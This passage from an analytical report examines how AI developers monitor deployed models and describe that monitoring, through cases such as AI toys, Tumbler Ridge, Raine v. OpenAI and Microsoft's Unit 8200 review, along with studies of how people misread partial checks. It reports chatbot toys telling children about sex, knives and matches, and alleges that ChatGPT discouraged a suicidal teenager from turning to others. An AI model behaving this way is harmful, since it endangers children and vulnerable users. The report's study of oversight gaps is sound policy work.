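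To settle the matter, a tester could say an unusual phrase to the toy at a recorded time, and the developer could search its logs for the phrase. The search would fail if the customer had zero data retention, the toy misheard the phrase, or a cloud host ran the model. But a match would identify the account, and the developer could then question or suspend the customer.

PIRG tested toys again in 2026, this time seven chatbot toys, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test, but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row and told researchers where to find bleach and knives. A newcomer, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The filters on both toys became less reliable as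 conversations went on, while Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long.

FoloToy, the toymaker that OpenAI suspended, had improved by the following year, while the one that OpenAI couldn't find had not. The suspension may have pushed FoloToy to fix its bear, but FoloToy also faced worldwide publicity and had announced its own audit, and each company may have changed models between the tests. Comparing two toys can't separate these causes, but it does show that a toymaker can make its product much safer, whether or not the developer is monitoring it.

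### Tumbler Ridge

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its software flagged a problem in the toy cases, but it did flag one before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then shot dead five children and a teacher at a school before killing herself, according to DW. OpenAI had detected, reviewed and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

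In an account first reported by The Wall Street Journal and summarised by Fortune (2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about conversations that described gun violence, and the company decided not to. Employees knew about the conversations, so a missed flag or an unread report does not explain the decision. Oversight fell short in the step from internal enforcement to an external warning.

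OpenAI's public account of its practice was accurate on this point. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer cases to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Its reviewers had applied much the same test in June. A careful reader would not have expected OpenAI to tell the police about every banned user who had written about guns.

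The dispute is therefore mainly about where OpenAI set its threshold, and a clearer sentence on its website wouldn't have changed the decision in June. Publishing the criteria earlier might still have helped, because Canadian police and officials could have argued before the shooting that a person can be dangerous without having typed out a plan.

Enforcement was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI closed an account belonging to the shooter in June, but this did not keep her off the service. In the letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's O'Leary disclosed that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after police had released her name. Many companies have this problem because new email addresses are free, but a reader who learns that a company "banned the user" will probably assume that the person can no longer use the service.

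A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting, although British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that it would have. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said afterwards that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report from OpenAI eight months before the attack might have persuaded officers who already knew the household to act, but they might equally have only added it to the file.

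In a letter to the town in April 2026, Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI had never denied that it didn't alert the police, and Altman did not concede in the letter that it had a legal duty to do so. In the lawsuits that victims' families have brought in California, OpenAI denies that it had such a duty.

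OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible and set up direct contacts with Canadian police, according to *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community*. O'Leary said a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. This change addresses the weakness in the June decision, though it will probably cause more false alarms. OpenAI may still have no name to give the police when a threat comes through an integrator's product.

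Nobody has yet shown that anyone in Tumbler Ridge took fewer precautions because of something OpenAI had said. The families may not need to show this, because their complaint is about what the company knew and did not disclose.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his depression and his wish to die. His parents found the conversations on his phone afterwards. On several occasions, the chatbot had discouraged him from turning to other people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

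Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software monitored Adam's conversations in real time and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. It allegedly rated 181 of them as more than 50% likely to concern self-harm and 23 as more than 90% likely. The lawyers allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that no safeguard ended a conversation or notified his parents.

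If the allegation is true, OpenAI's software detected the danger but no effective action followed. Lack of access to the text would not explain this, because Adam used OpenAI's own app, where the company can see more than it can on any downstream route. The complaint also alleges that detection failed on the day Adam died, when the software gave no self-harm score to a photograph he sent.

Scale partly explains why oversight fell short. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If one trained reviewer could assess 100 conversations a day, five days a week, the company would need about 2,400 reviewers to read one conversation from each of those users.

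A company could reduce that work by adding up flags for each user. Far fewer people would have dozens of flags, a rising weekly count and 23 messages scored above 90%. OpenAI held all of that information under one account, whereas a developer supplying a toymaker would have to pick out one child's messages from all of the toymaker's traffic. The scores would have given reviewers good reason to look at this user before most others, though they don't show what the right response would have been.

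OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that it had caused Adam's death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. It argued that he had broken its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

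The 100 referrals are relevant to whether the model behaved responsibly, and a jury may find them important, but they don't rebut the allegation about monitoring. ChatGPT made them only to Adam, in the private conversation where he was describing his plans, and no adult learned of them. They may even help the parents, since a system that suggested help more than 100 times had apparently detected the danger each time.

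OpenAI's argument about its terms has a similar weakness, because a rule that teenagers need a parent's consent protects them only if somebody checks their age or asks the parent. The company began offering parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died. They include alerts to parents when trained reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, though Florida alleges that the alerts cover too little.

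OpenAI had made no specific promise to Adam's parents that it would watch his conversations or contact them. To claim that they relied on a more general assurance, they would have to show that it led them to supervise him less, but they learned what he had been discussing only after his death. Their main claims are that the product was badly designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and they can make both without showing that OpenAI broke a promise to monitor him.

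### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft published a limit on what it could see, then discovered misuse that the limit didn't cover. In early 2025, journalists and some Microsoft employees pressed the company about the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. In May it announced that it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza.

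In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. It also couldn't see the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its review therefore covered neither. Microsoft was acting as a cloud host and software seller, but a developer that releases downloadable weights would have to acknowledge much the same limits.

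Microsoft's announcement of its finding about harm in Gaza also said that the company couldn't see what the Israeli military did with some of its products. Critics quickly asked how, without that information, Microsoft could reassure the public.

On 6 August, the Guardian published a more specific account with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands. Some of their sources said that intelligence officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes.

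The customer had stored these recordings on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, so neither of the limits Microsoft had published in May applied to them. Microsoft still hadn't known what the recordings contained, because it had promised not to read customers' content. A reader of the May announcement could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft couldn't see what happened outside its cloud, but also, wrongly in the case of these recordings, that it could see what happened inside it.

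Microsoft opened another review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including evidence that the defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, on the grounds that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

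Smith explained that the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. A host can therefore learn a good deal without reading content, including how much storage a customer buys and in which country. Its employees may also have discussed what the storage was for. Smith also credited the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

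Microsoft already had those business records in May, so it is unclear why the first review did not find what the second did. The Guardian gave the second review a specific unit, place and type of data to look for, and the company may have needed those details to find the relevant documents. The first reviewers also may not have looked hard enough. In either case, the statement "we found no evidence" gave less assurance than most readers would have thought.

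Stating the limit helped a little. It made clear that the May review did not cover software on military servers, and it kept Microsoft from claiming more than it knew about them. It would have helped more if the company had added that it does not inspect what customers store on Azure and that its reviewers had not done so. Adding this would have respected customers' privacy just as much and disclosed the gap that later proved important.

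Ending the services also had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. As with FoloToy's bear and the second ChatGPT account, the misuse could continue after a company ended its own part in it.

There is no sign that anyone relied on Microsoft's assurance for their safety. The Palestinians whose calls were recorded had no contract with Microsoft and probably didn't know that it held the recordings. Investors and employees may have been reassured in May, but none has been shown to have acted differently as a result.

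### What case reports can and can't prove

The cases differ in who noticed the problem and in where the protection stopped.

| Case | Who noticed first | Where protection stopped | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's bear | PIRG, as far as anyone knows | Detection, or action on a flag | Whether OpenAI's software had flagged the bear |
| Alilo's bunny | PIRG | Possibly before detection, if OpenAI never received the text | Which model and account the bunny used |
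| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's software | External warning | Whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting |
| *Raine* | OpenAI's software, according to the complaint | Intervention after the flags, according to the complaint | What OpenAI did with the flags, and whether it caused the death |
| Unit 8200 | Journalists and their sources | Detection, since Microsoft did not read stored files | How the military used the recordings |

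A single case can disprove a general assurance. Conversations with one toy bear, Kumma, were enough for PIRG to show that OpenAI's rules and monitoring did not "ensure" that a toy was safe. A case can also show which step failed, if the company discloses enough. Tumbler Ridge, the most harmful of these failures, is one of the best understood because OpenAI has disclosed far more about it than about FoloToy.

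Reliance has not been proved in any of the five cases. One reason is that the investigators were looking for other things. PIRG, for example, tested toys and questioned developers, but did not ask the toymakers' engineers why they had left out a filter. Reliance also tends to leave little evidence, because it often consists of not taking a precaution. An internal email might record the decision, but it would usually come out only in a lawsuit. Experiments can test whether people take fewer precautions after reading an assurance, but they can't establish what a particular parent or engineer believed.

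The lack of proof of reliance is therefore weak evidence that false assurance is rare. It is a better reason not to describe these cases as examples of reliance. In Tumbler Ridge and *Raine*, the strongest complaint is that a company had information and did too little with it, which would be a valid complaint even if nobody had read the company's policies.

Case reports are also weak evidence of how common such failures are. Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 test gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. Even if PIRG had chosen the seven at random, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 4% to 71%. PIRG did not choose them at random, and one of the two had already failed. There are many more toys to test. A coalition of child-safety groups counted over 50 on Amazon's US site in November 2026, Daily Voice reported, and Murray and colleagues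 put the number of AI toy companies in China at over 1,500.

A count of news stories misses most of oversight's successes and an unknown number of its failures. No journalist writes about it when a developer's software catches a dangerous toy in its first week and the developer closes the account. A toy that misbehaves in a home where nobody is listening also goes unreported.

Claims are also stated with more certainty as people repeat them. Murray and colleagues wrote that at least three of their toys "seem to rely in part" on some version of ChatGPT. In the California committee's analysis, three of the toys simply "relied" on it. The PIRG email that Giese reprinted claims that AI companies have called their own products unsafe for children under 13. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI's own wording was that ChatGPT is "not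 meant for" children under 13 and may produce unsuitable output.

These changes are small, but the committee was using its analysis to consider a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots, which the state Senate had already passed 39 to 0. The committee quoted Kumma's answers about matches and sex at length. Those answers are good evidence that one bear was unsafe in November 2025, but a year later PIRG found that the same bear had become one of the safer toys.

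## How people read warnings, disclaimers and partial checks

Nobody has proved that a parent or toymaker relied on a developer's monitoring, but researchers have run experiments on how people read similar statements about fact-checks, food supplements and audits. Suppose Wexcombe writes that it scans conversations on its own API and receives none from cloud hosts. A parent might notice only the first half and trust every bear more, including those whose conversations nobody scans. Or the parent might read the second half and still believe somebody at Wexcombe is listening. None of the experiments used an AI developer's statement, so they are only indirect evidence of how likely either mistake is.

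### Trust in what nobody checked

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so a story without a warning may have passed a check or may never have been checked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers assume that stories without a warning have passed.

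In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw warnings on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the average rating of false headlines without warnings from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are tiny, but the rise for headlines without warnings was about a third as large as the fall for those with them.

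The second experiment produced larger effects. The researchers asked 1,568 people who share political content online whether they would consider sharing each headline, and told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third group saw those stamps as well as a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

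| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The researchers had told the "FALSE"-only group that neither unchecked headlines nor headlines Snopes had found true would carry a stamp. Even so, 38.3% of that group said afterwards that Snopes had checked and verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps. Explaining the system in advance didn't prevent the mistake, but marking the checked items made it much less common.

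Some of the extra trust was justified. Imagine a reader who starts by assuming that half the headlines are true, and who knows that Snopes checks 75% of them and makes no errors. With "FALSE" stamps only, a false headline escapes a stamp only if nobody checked it, so

probability that an unstamped headline is true = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%.

That reader would be right to trust unstamped headlines more on average, but would still misjudge the false ones that Snopes had not checked. Once true headlines get stamps too, a missing stamp means only that the headline was not checked, and the probability that it is true returns to 50%.

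A parent who hears that Wexcombe has suspended a toymaker could likewise come to trust the remaining bears a little more. This would be right if Wexcombe scanned every bear equally well, but it can't catch a bear that runs through a cloud host, so the suspension is no evidence about that bear. The parent can't correct for this without knowing which route the bear uses.

The comparison with "TRUE" stamps is imperfect, because those stamps give the result of a check. "Scanned by Wexcombe" would mean only that checking takes place, and a parent could misread it as a finding that the bear is safe. Marking the scanned bears might therefore reduce misplaced trust in the others but create too much trust in the marked ones. It could also be unfair to a toymaker that uses a cloud host and runs an excellent filter of its own. In the experiment, people were less willing to share unstamped true headlines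 than they were when no headlines had stamps, and the toymaker might lose customers in the same way.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase belief in false news overall if fewer than about a third of false headlines carried one. The table gives a similar figure for sharing. A stamp cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points and the lack of one raised it by 6.4, so the two effects balance when about 32% of false headlines have stamps. That threshold shouldn't be applied to AI monitoring, but the arithmetic is relevant to a developer that scans a small part of its traffic and widely advertises that it does, because a small increase in trust across many unscanned products can outweigh a larger benefit for the few that are scanned.

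The participants weren't a representative sample, and they answered questions about hypothetical sharing. A parent usually looks at one bear, but the participants saw stamped and unstamped headlines side by side, which may have strengthened the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles and trusted the ones attributed to AI less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. The implied truth effect might likewise be stronger on a shopping page that compares ten toys than on the box of a single toy.

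### Labels on AI-made content

Newer experiments test whether labelling some content as AI-made raises trust in the rest. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images, half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

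Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image, compared with 82.1% when the AI image had no label. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels. That difference was only just statistically significant, but there was stronger evidence that they believed more of the false claims with human-made images.

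The label described only how someone had made an image, but participants apparently used it to judge whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything that was false. Alternatively, the labels may have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and either could apply to toys. A parent who reads that Wexcombe scans for sexual content might assume that it also scans for dangerous advice, or might stop thinking about matches.

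People can also rely on a safeguard they doubt. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without labels. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but the same participants still used the labels to judge claims. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on 21 pooled experiments with 14,133 participants. So a survey showing that parents distrust AI companies would be poor evidence that parents ignore those companies' assurances.

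Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did not find that labels increased trust in unlabelled content. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, labels reduced belief in the labelled headlines but had no statistically significant effect on the others. Even "false" labels did not significantly raise ratings of unlabelled true headlines, which conflicts with Pennycook and colleagues' result.

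This is weaker counter-evidence than it first appears. In the second experiment, AI labels lowered headlines' ratings by 0.11 points on a six-point scale, while ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). The estimated rise was about a third as large as the fall, the same ratio that Pennycook and colleagues found, but the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish a rise of that size from no effect. It also tested text headlines, and people may respond differently to images.

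*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misinformation lowered belief in true news as well as false news. Labels on particular false headlines reduced belief in those headlines more than the general warning did. If Wexcombe warned parents that "AI toys may not be monitored", the warning might make them suspicious of every bear without helping them identify the unmonitored ones.

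Together, these studies make it likely that checking some items somewhat increases trust in the unchecked ones, at least when people see checked and unchecked items together. The effect is small in most of the studies, and its size for a statement about monitoring is unknown.

### The disclaimer on dietary supplements

American supplement makers don't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to claim that a product supports the body's normal functions. Under a 1994 law, a label that makes such a claim must state that the FDA has not evaluated it and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent disease. A statement that Wexcombe doesn't scan a bear would serve a similar purpose by correcting the natural assumption that a well-known organisation has checked the product.

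The supplement disclaimer has mostly failed to correct that assumption. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a *Health Affairs* review of 11 studies. When researchers randomly showed people products with or without the disclaimer, it made little difference to people's opinions of the products. Many people still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after seeing a notice that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users agreed with an incorrect statement about supplements.

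Experience with a product can change how someone reads its disclaimer. In two experiments, marketing researchers compared heavy users, light users and non-users of supplements. The disclaimer generally didn't affect beliefs about whether supplements were safe or effective, but heavy users responded differently from the other two groups. Similarly, a toymaker that has used Wexcombe's API for years may read a statement about monitoring differently from a parent buying their first AI toy, so testing the statement on one can't establish how the other will react.

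Some people never notice the supplement disclaimer, which larger print might fix. Others notice it but dismiss it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. Larger print would do little for them. The researchers also found that FDA approval made consumers think a product was safer. People therefore seem to respond more to being told that someone has checked a product than to being told that nobody has. If the same is true of monitoring, Wexcombe would correct more false beliefs by withdrawing a broad claim than by adding an exception to it.

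Disclaimers can mislead people. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, examined 18 experimental studies and found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers benefit consumers. They then showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw a disclaimer that Florida required were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials.

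But some disclaimers do change beliefs. An FTC study concluded that "strong" disclaimers could significantly affect how much scientific proof consumers thought lay behind a health claim, according to The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*. So the failures don't prove that readers can't understand a limit. The supplement disclaimer has fixed wording that people have seen on many bottles, and Wexcombe could write something plainer and more specific. It is harder to predict whether parents would notice it outside an experiment, because study participants have usually been asked to look at the page.

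### What readers expect of auditors

Professional readers can also misunderstand a limited check. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Many people who use the accounts expect more, especially that the auditor will detect fraud. Accountants call this difference the audit expectation gap.

The international auditing standard ISA 700 requires auditors to explain in their reports what they and the company's managers are each responsible for. Gold, Gronewold and Pott tested an early version of these explanations in *Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor's Report*. The participants were experienced auditors, financial analysts and students. Everyone read a short description of a company, a summary of its accounts, and either the full audit report with its explanations or only the auditor's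 opinion.

The German results appeared in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012). Auditors and users largely agreed about the managers' responsibilities and the reliability of the accounts but disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow that disagreement. The researchers handed the report to the participants, so failure to find it can't explain the result. The users seem to have kept their earlier idea of what auditors do, even after reading a description of the auditor's actual role.

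The result suggests that developers may be wrong to expect procurement staff to understand technical documentation. An engineer who believes that "the API is monitored" may read an accurate account of the monitoring and still leave out the toymaker's own filter. But an explanation might work better for chatbot monitoring, because people have had decades to form expectations of auditors, and fewer have firm ideas about who reads a chatbot's conversations.

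The auditing profession has kept adding explanation to audit reports. A 2016 revision of ISA 700 required reports to describe each party's responsibilities more fully, partly to reduce the expectation gap. ACCA, an international accountancy body, has since acknowledged the "failure of that gap to close".

Part of the reason may be that better explanations can correct only misunderstandings. Quick, an auditing researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, notes that the profession has blamed the gap on misperceptions among users and the public. But some of the gap exists because the rules don't impose duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors, and some because auditors perform their existing duties badly. If parents reasonably want Wexcombe to scan for dangerous advice and it doesn't, telling them so corrects their beliefs but doesn't make their children safer. If Wexcombe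 says it scans but its scanner is broken, the statement is false even if parents understand it perfectly.

### Beliefs about privacy policies and chatbots

Most people never read the policies that describe a company's limits, and some take the existence of a policy as a promise of protection. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018), in *Persistent Misperceptions*, compared six national surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. Each asked, in varying words, whether a company with a privacy policy keeps users' information to itself, or at least asks permission before sharing it. A privacy policy guarantees neither, because it may disclose that the company shares the data. Across the surveys, between 54% and 73% of those who gave a definite answer were wrong.

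Three of the surveys used almost the same question. Excluding people who were unsure or didn't answer, the proportion who answered wrongly fell from 73% in 2009 to 65% in 2012 and 63% in 2015. Among all respondents, the proportion who held the false belief was roughly 62%, 53% and 58%, so the decline was less steady. In 2018, nearly 60% either believed the statement or didn't know, according to the ACLU of Florida. The comparable figure for 2015 is about 65%.

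In all three surveys, women, people with less education and people with incomes under $100,000 were more likely to answer wrongly. Age made no significant difference, so the misunderstanding may not disappear as people who grew up with the internet become parents.

Turow told Pew Research Center that many people never read privacy policies, so the confusion begins with what they assume a privacy policy is. The words "privacy policy" sound like a promise of privacy. "Usage policy" sounds more like a set of rules for the user, so fewer people may mistake it for protection. A page headed "Child safety" or "Post-Deployment Monitoring" is more likely to be mistaken for it, because a parent may read only the heading.

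Most studies of chatbot users have been about privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had used general chatbots for mental health. Seven thought health regulations such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covered their conversations, though HIPAA doesn't apply to most chatbot services. Seventeen had only vague ideas of how companies might store or use what they wrote. One participant equated ChatGPT with a licensed professional. Someone with that view might also expect a chatbot to get help in an emergency, as a therapist would, but this is a guess based on one remark about privacy.

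*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that participants often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more concerned or more careful. A parent could likewise understand exactly which bears Wexcombe scans and not change their behavior.

Users may not become more cautious when more companies are involved. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to go through the steps of booking a hotel with each of two chatbots and draw where their data went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used Expedia's. Participants had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement, which involved two companies, and trusted it more. The study concerned personal data, not protection from harm,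 but it gives some reason to doubt that parents will work out for themselves that a toymaker, a cloud host and a developer each see different parts of a toy bear's conversations.

These interviews can't show how common any belief is. None of the studies asked a representative sample whether employees read chatbot conversations, or whether a dangerous message would bring help. A survey would need to ask the two questions separately, because someone might reasonably believe that no employee reads ordinary conversations but that software would raise an alarm in an emergency.

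### An experiment on the statement itself

A headline takes seconds to judge, and the reader loses little by being wrong. Parents choosing a toy have more reason to read carefully, and an engineer can telephone Wexcombe's sales staff. Both might do better than the participants in the existing studies. But they might keep a mistaken belief for years, since nothing corrects a parent while the toy bear causes no problems.

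A direct test could show each participant one of five versions of Wexcombe's child-safety page, chosen at random. All five would contain the same rule against exposing children to dangerous content.

| Version | What it adds to the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule only | Nothing about monitoring |
| Broad claim | "We monitor and enforce our rules" |
| Distant limit | The broad claim, with the unmonitored routes listed on a linked page |
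| Limit beside the claim | "We scan conversations on our own API. We receive none from cloud hosts." |
| Full list | Every route, marked as scanned or not scanned |

Participants would also see the box of a talking bear. Half the boxes would state that the bear uses Wexcombe's API, and half that it uses Wexcombe's model through a cloud host. In the experiment, Wexcombe would scan only the API version, so the researchers would know which beliefs were correct.

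The questions could start out very general and become more specific, as they did in January 1996 when the FTC tested 29 advertisements for invented food products on about 1,700 shoppers. The FTC used this order so that interviewers wouldn't suggest the answer too early. Here, the first question could be "What, if anything, would happen if the bear told a child how to light a match?" Participants would then estimate the chance that software would scan the conversation, that an employee would read it, that Wexcombe would act against the toymaker, and that anyone would tell the parent.

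The experiment should also measure precautions, because knowing about a gap doesn't always make people more careful. Parents could receive $20 and choose whether to spend $5 of it on a version of the bear that lets them read its conversations. Engineers could divide a fixed budget between a safety filter and other features. If engineers spent less on the filter after reading the broad claim than after reading the rule alone, that would be experimental evidence of reliance.

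The main result should be the difference between the two bears in how many parents expect scanning. Suppose that with the broad claim, 60% expect it whichever bear they see. If another version leaves the figure at 60% for the API bear but lowers it to 20% for the cloud-host bear, parents have understood the limit. If it lowers the figure to 30% for both, they have only become more suspicious. Measuring average trust would not show which of these had happened.

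An experiment testing the statement should require half of the participants to find the page themselves on a mock website. Supplement disclaimers often fail because people don't notice them, so showing the statement to every participant would make it look more effective than it is.

Testing five pages with two bears requires ten groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, the researchers would need about 385 parents in each group, or 3,850 in total. They would need more to compare parents who had to search for the page with parents who didn't. With 60 people in each group, the number of shoppers the FTC used per advertisement, they could detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points. They are unlikely to be able to recruit thousands of toy engineers, so that part of the study might compare just two pages, one with the broad claim and one with the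 limit beside the claim. With 100 engineers in each group, it could detect a difference of about 20 points.

A smaller experiment could test for something like the implied truth effect. Some parents would read that Wexcombe had suspended another toymaker, and then all the parents would rate how much they trust a bear that runs through a cloud host. If the news raised trust in the bear, the researchers could test whether showing parents the full list of routes removed the increase, as "TRUE" stamps did for headlines.

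An online experiment can't show whether parents gradually stop paying attention at home. To test this, researchers could lend families a bear they had already tested thoroughly, give different families different statements about monitoring, and count how often parents opened the conversation log over two months.

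## What a public statement of monitoring coverage should contain

Developers have to describe their monitoring before anyone has run such experiments. Wexcombe could give a broad assurance ("we monitor for misuse"), a general disclaimer ("customers are responsible for their products"), or a bounded promise that names what Wexcombe does and doesn't monitor.

### Which kind of statement to make

A broad assurance about monitoring doesn't reveal to potential attackers which routes nobody monitors, and it stays true when engineers replace a classifier or add a cloud host. It may also be the safest choice in a private lawsuit in the United States. *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, a 2025 federal appeals court decision reproduced by FindLaw, concerned a dating app that described itself as "designed to create a safe and secure environment". The plaintiff alleged that four men he had met through the app at the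 age of 15 had raped him. The court held that section 230, the statute that protects websites, barred his claim over that description, and added that the description was too general to enforce.

A vague statement such as "We monitor for misuse" deters attackers because they may overestimate the monitoring, but it also misleads the people who need protection. Parents, for example, may think the monitoring covers more than it does.

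The best argument for the disclaimer is that the integrator can protect people better. A toymaker, unlike Wexcombe, knows that its users are children, can put a filter in the bear and can email the parents. If each company thinks the other might be checking, perhaps neither will check. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a guide from an industry coalition, therefore recommends exactly one accountable party for each activity.

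But a disclaimer leaves out who is checking. AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for what they and their users put in and for what the models produce, then adds in the next sentence that it may scan for abuse. A toymaker that read only the first sentence would know it was responsible for a dangerous answer, but not whether AWS might catch it.

A bounded promise takes more work to write and keep accurate. It is still the best choice for the people at risk, because no other kind of promise would show the toymaker that Wexcombe doesn't scan for dangerous advice and that the toymaker has to build its own filter. It also gives a regulator a claim to check.

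### Precedents in cloud computing and online dating

Cloud companies already publish how they divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, where the customer's tasks depend on the service it uses. Microsoft publishes a version for AI that covers the platform running the model, the application, and how people use it. A customer that buys a finished product from Microsoft has the least to do, and one that builds its own model has the most.

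CoSAI divides the work among eight roles. The company that trains a model has to test it, document it and disclose its vulnerabilities, and whoever runs the model has to monitor its output. Wexcombe would hold both roles on its own API. If the model ran on a cloud host, the host would have to monitor it, and if the toymaker downloaded the weights, the toymaker would.

This is a sensible default because it assigns monitoring to a company that can see the text. But CoSAI also makes the company that builds the application responsible for filtering output, so a toymaker and a host could each expect the other to block an answer about matches. None of the eight roles represents third parties who don't use the product. Users have a role that includes a duty to report anomalies, but the bear's user is a child, who may not be able to do that.

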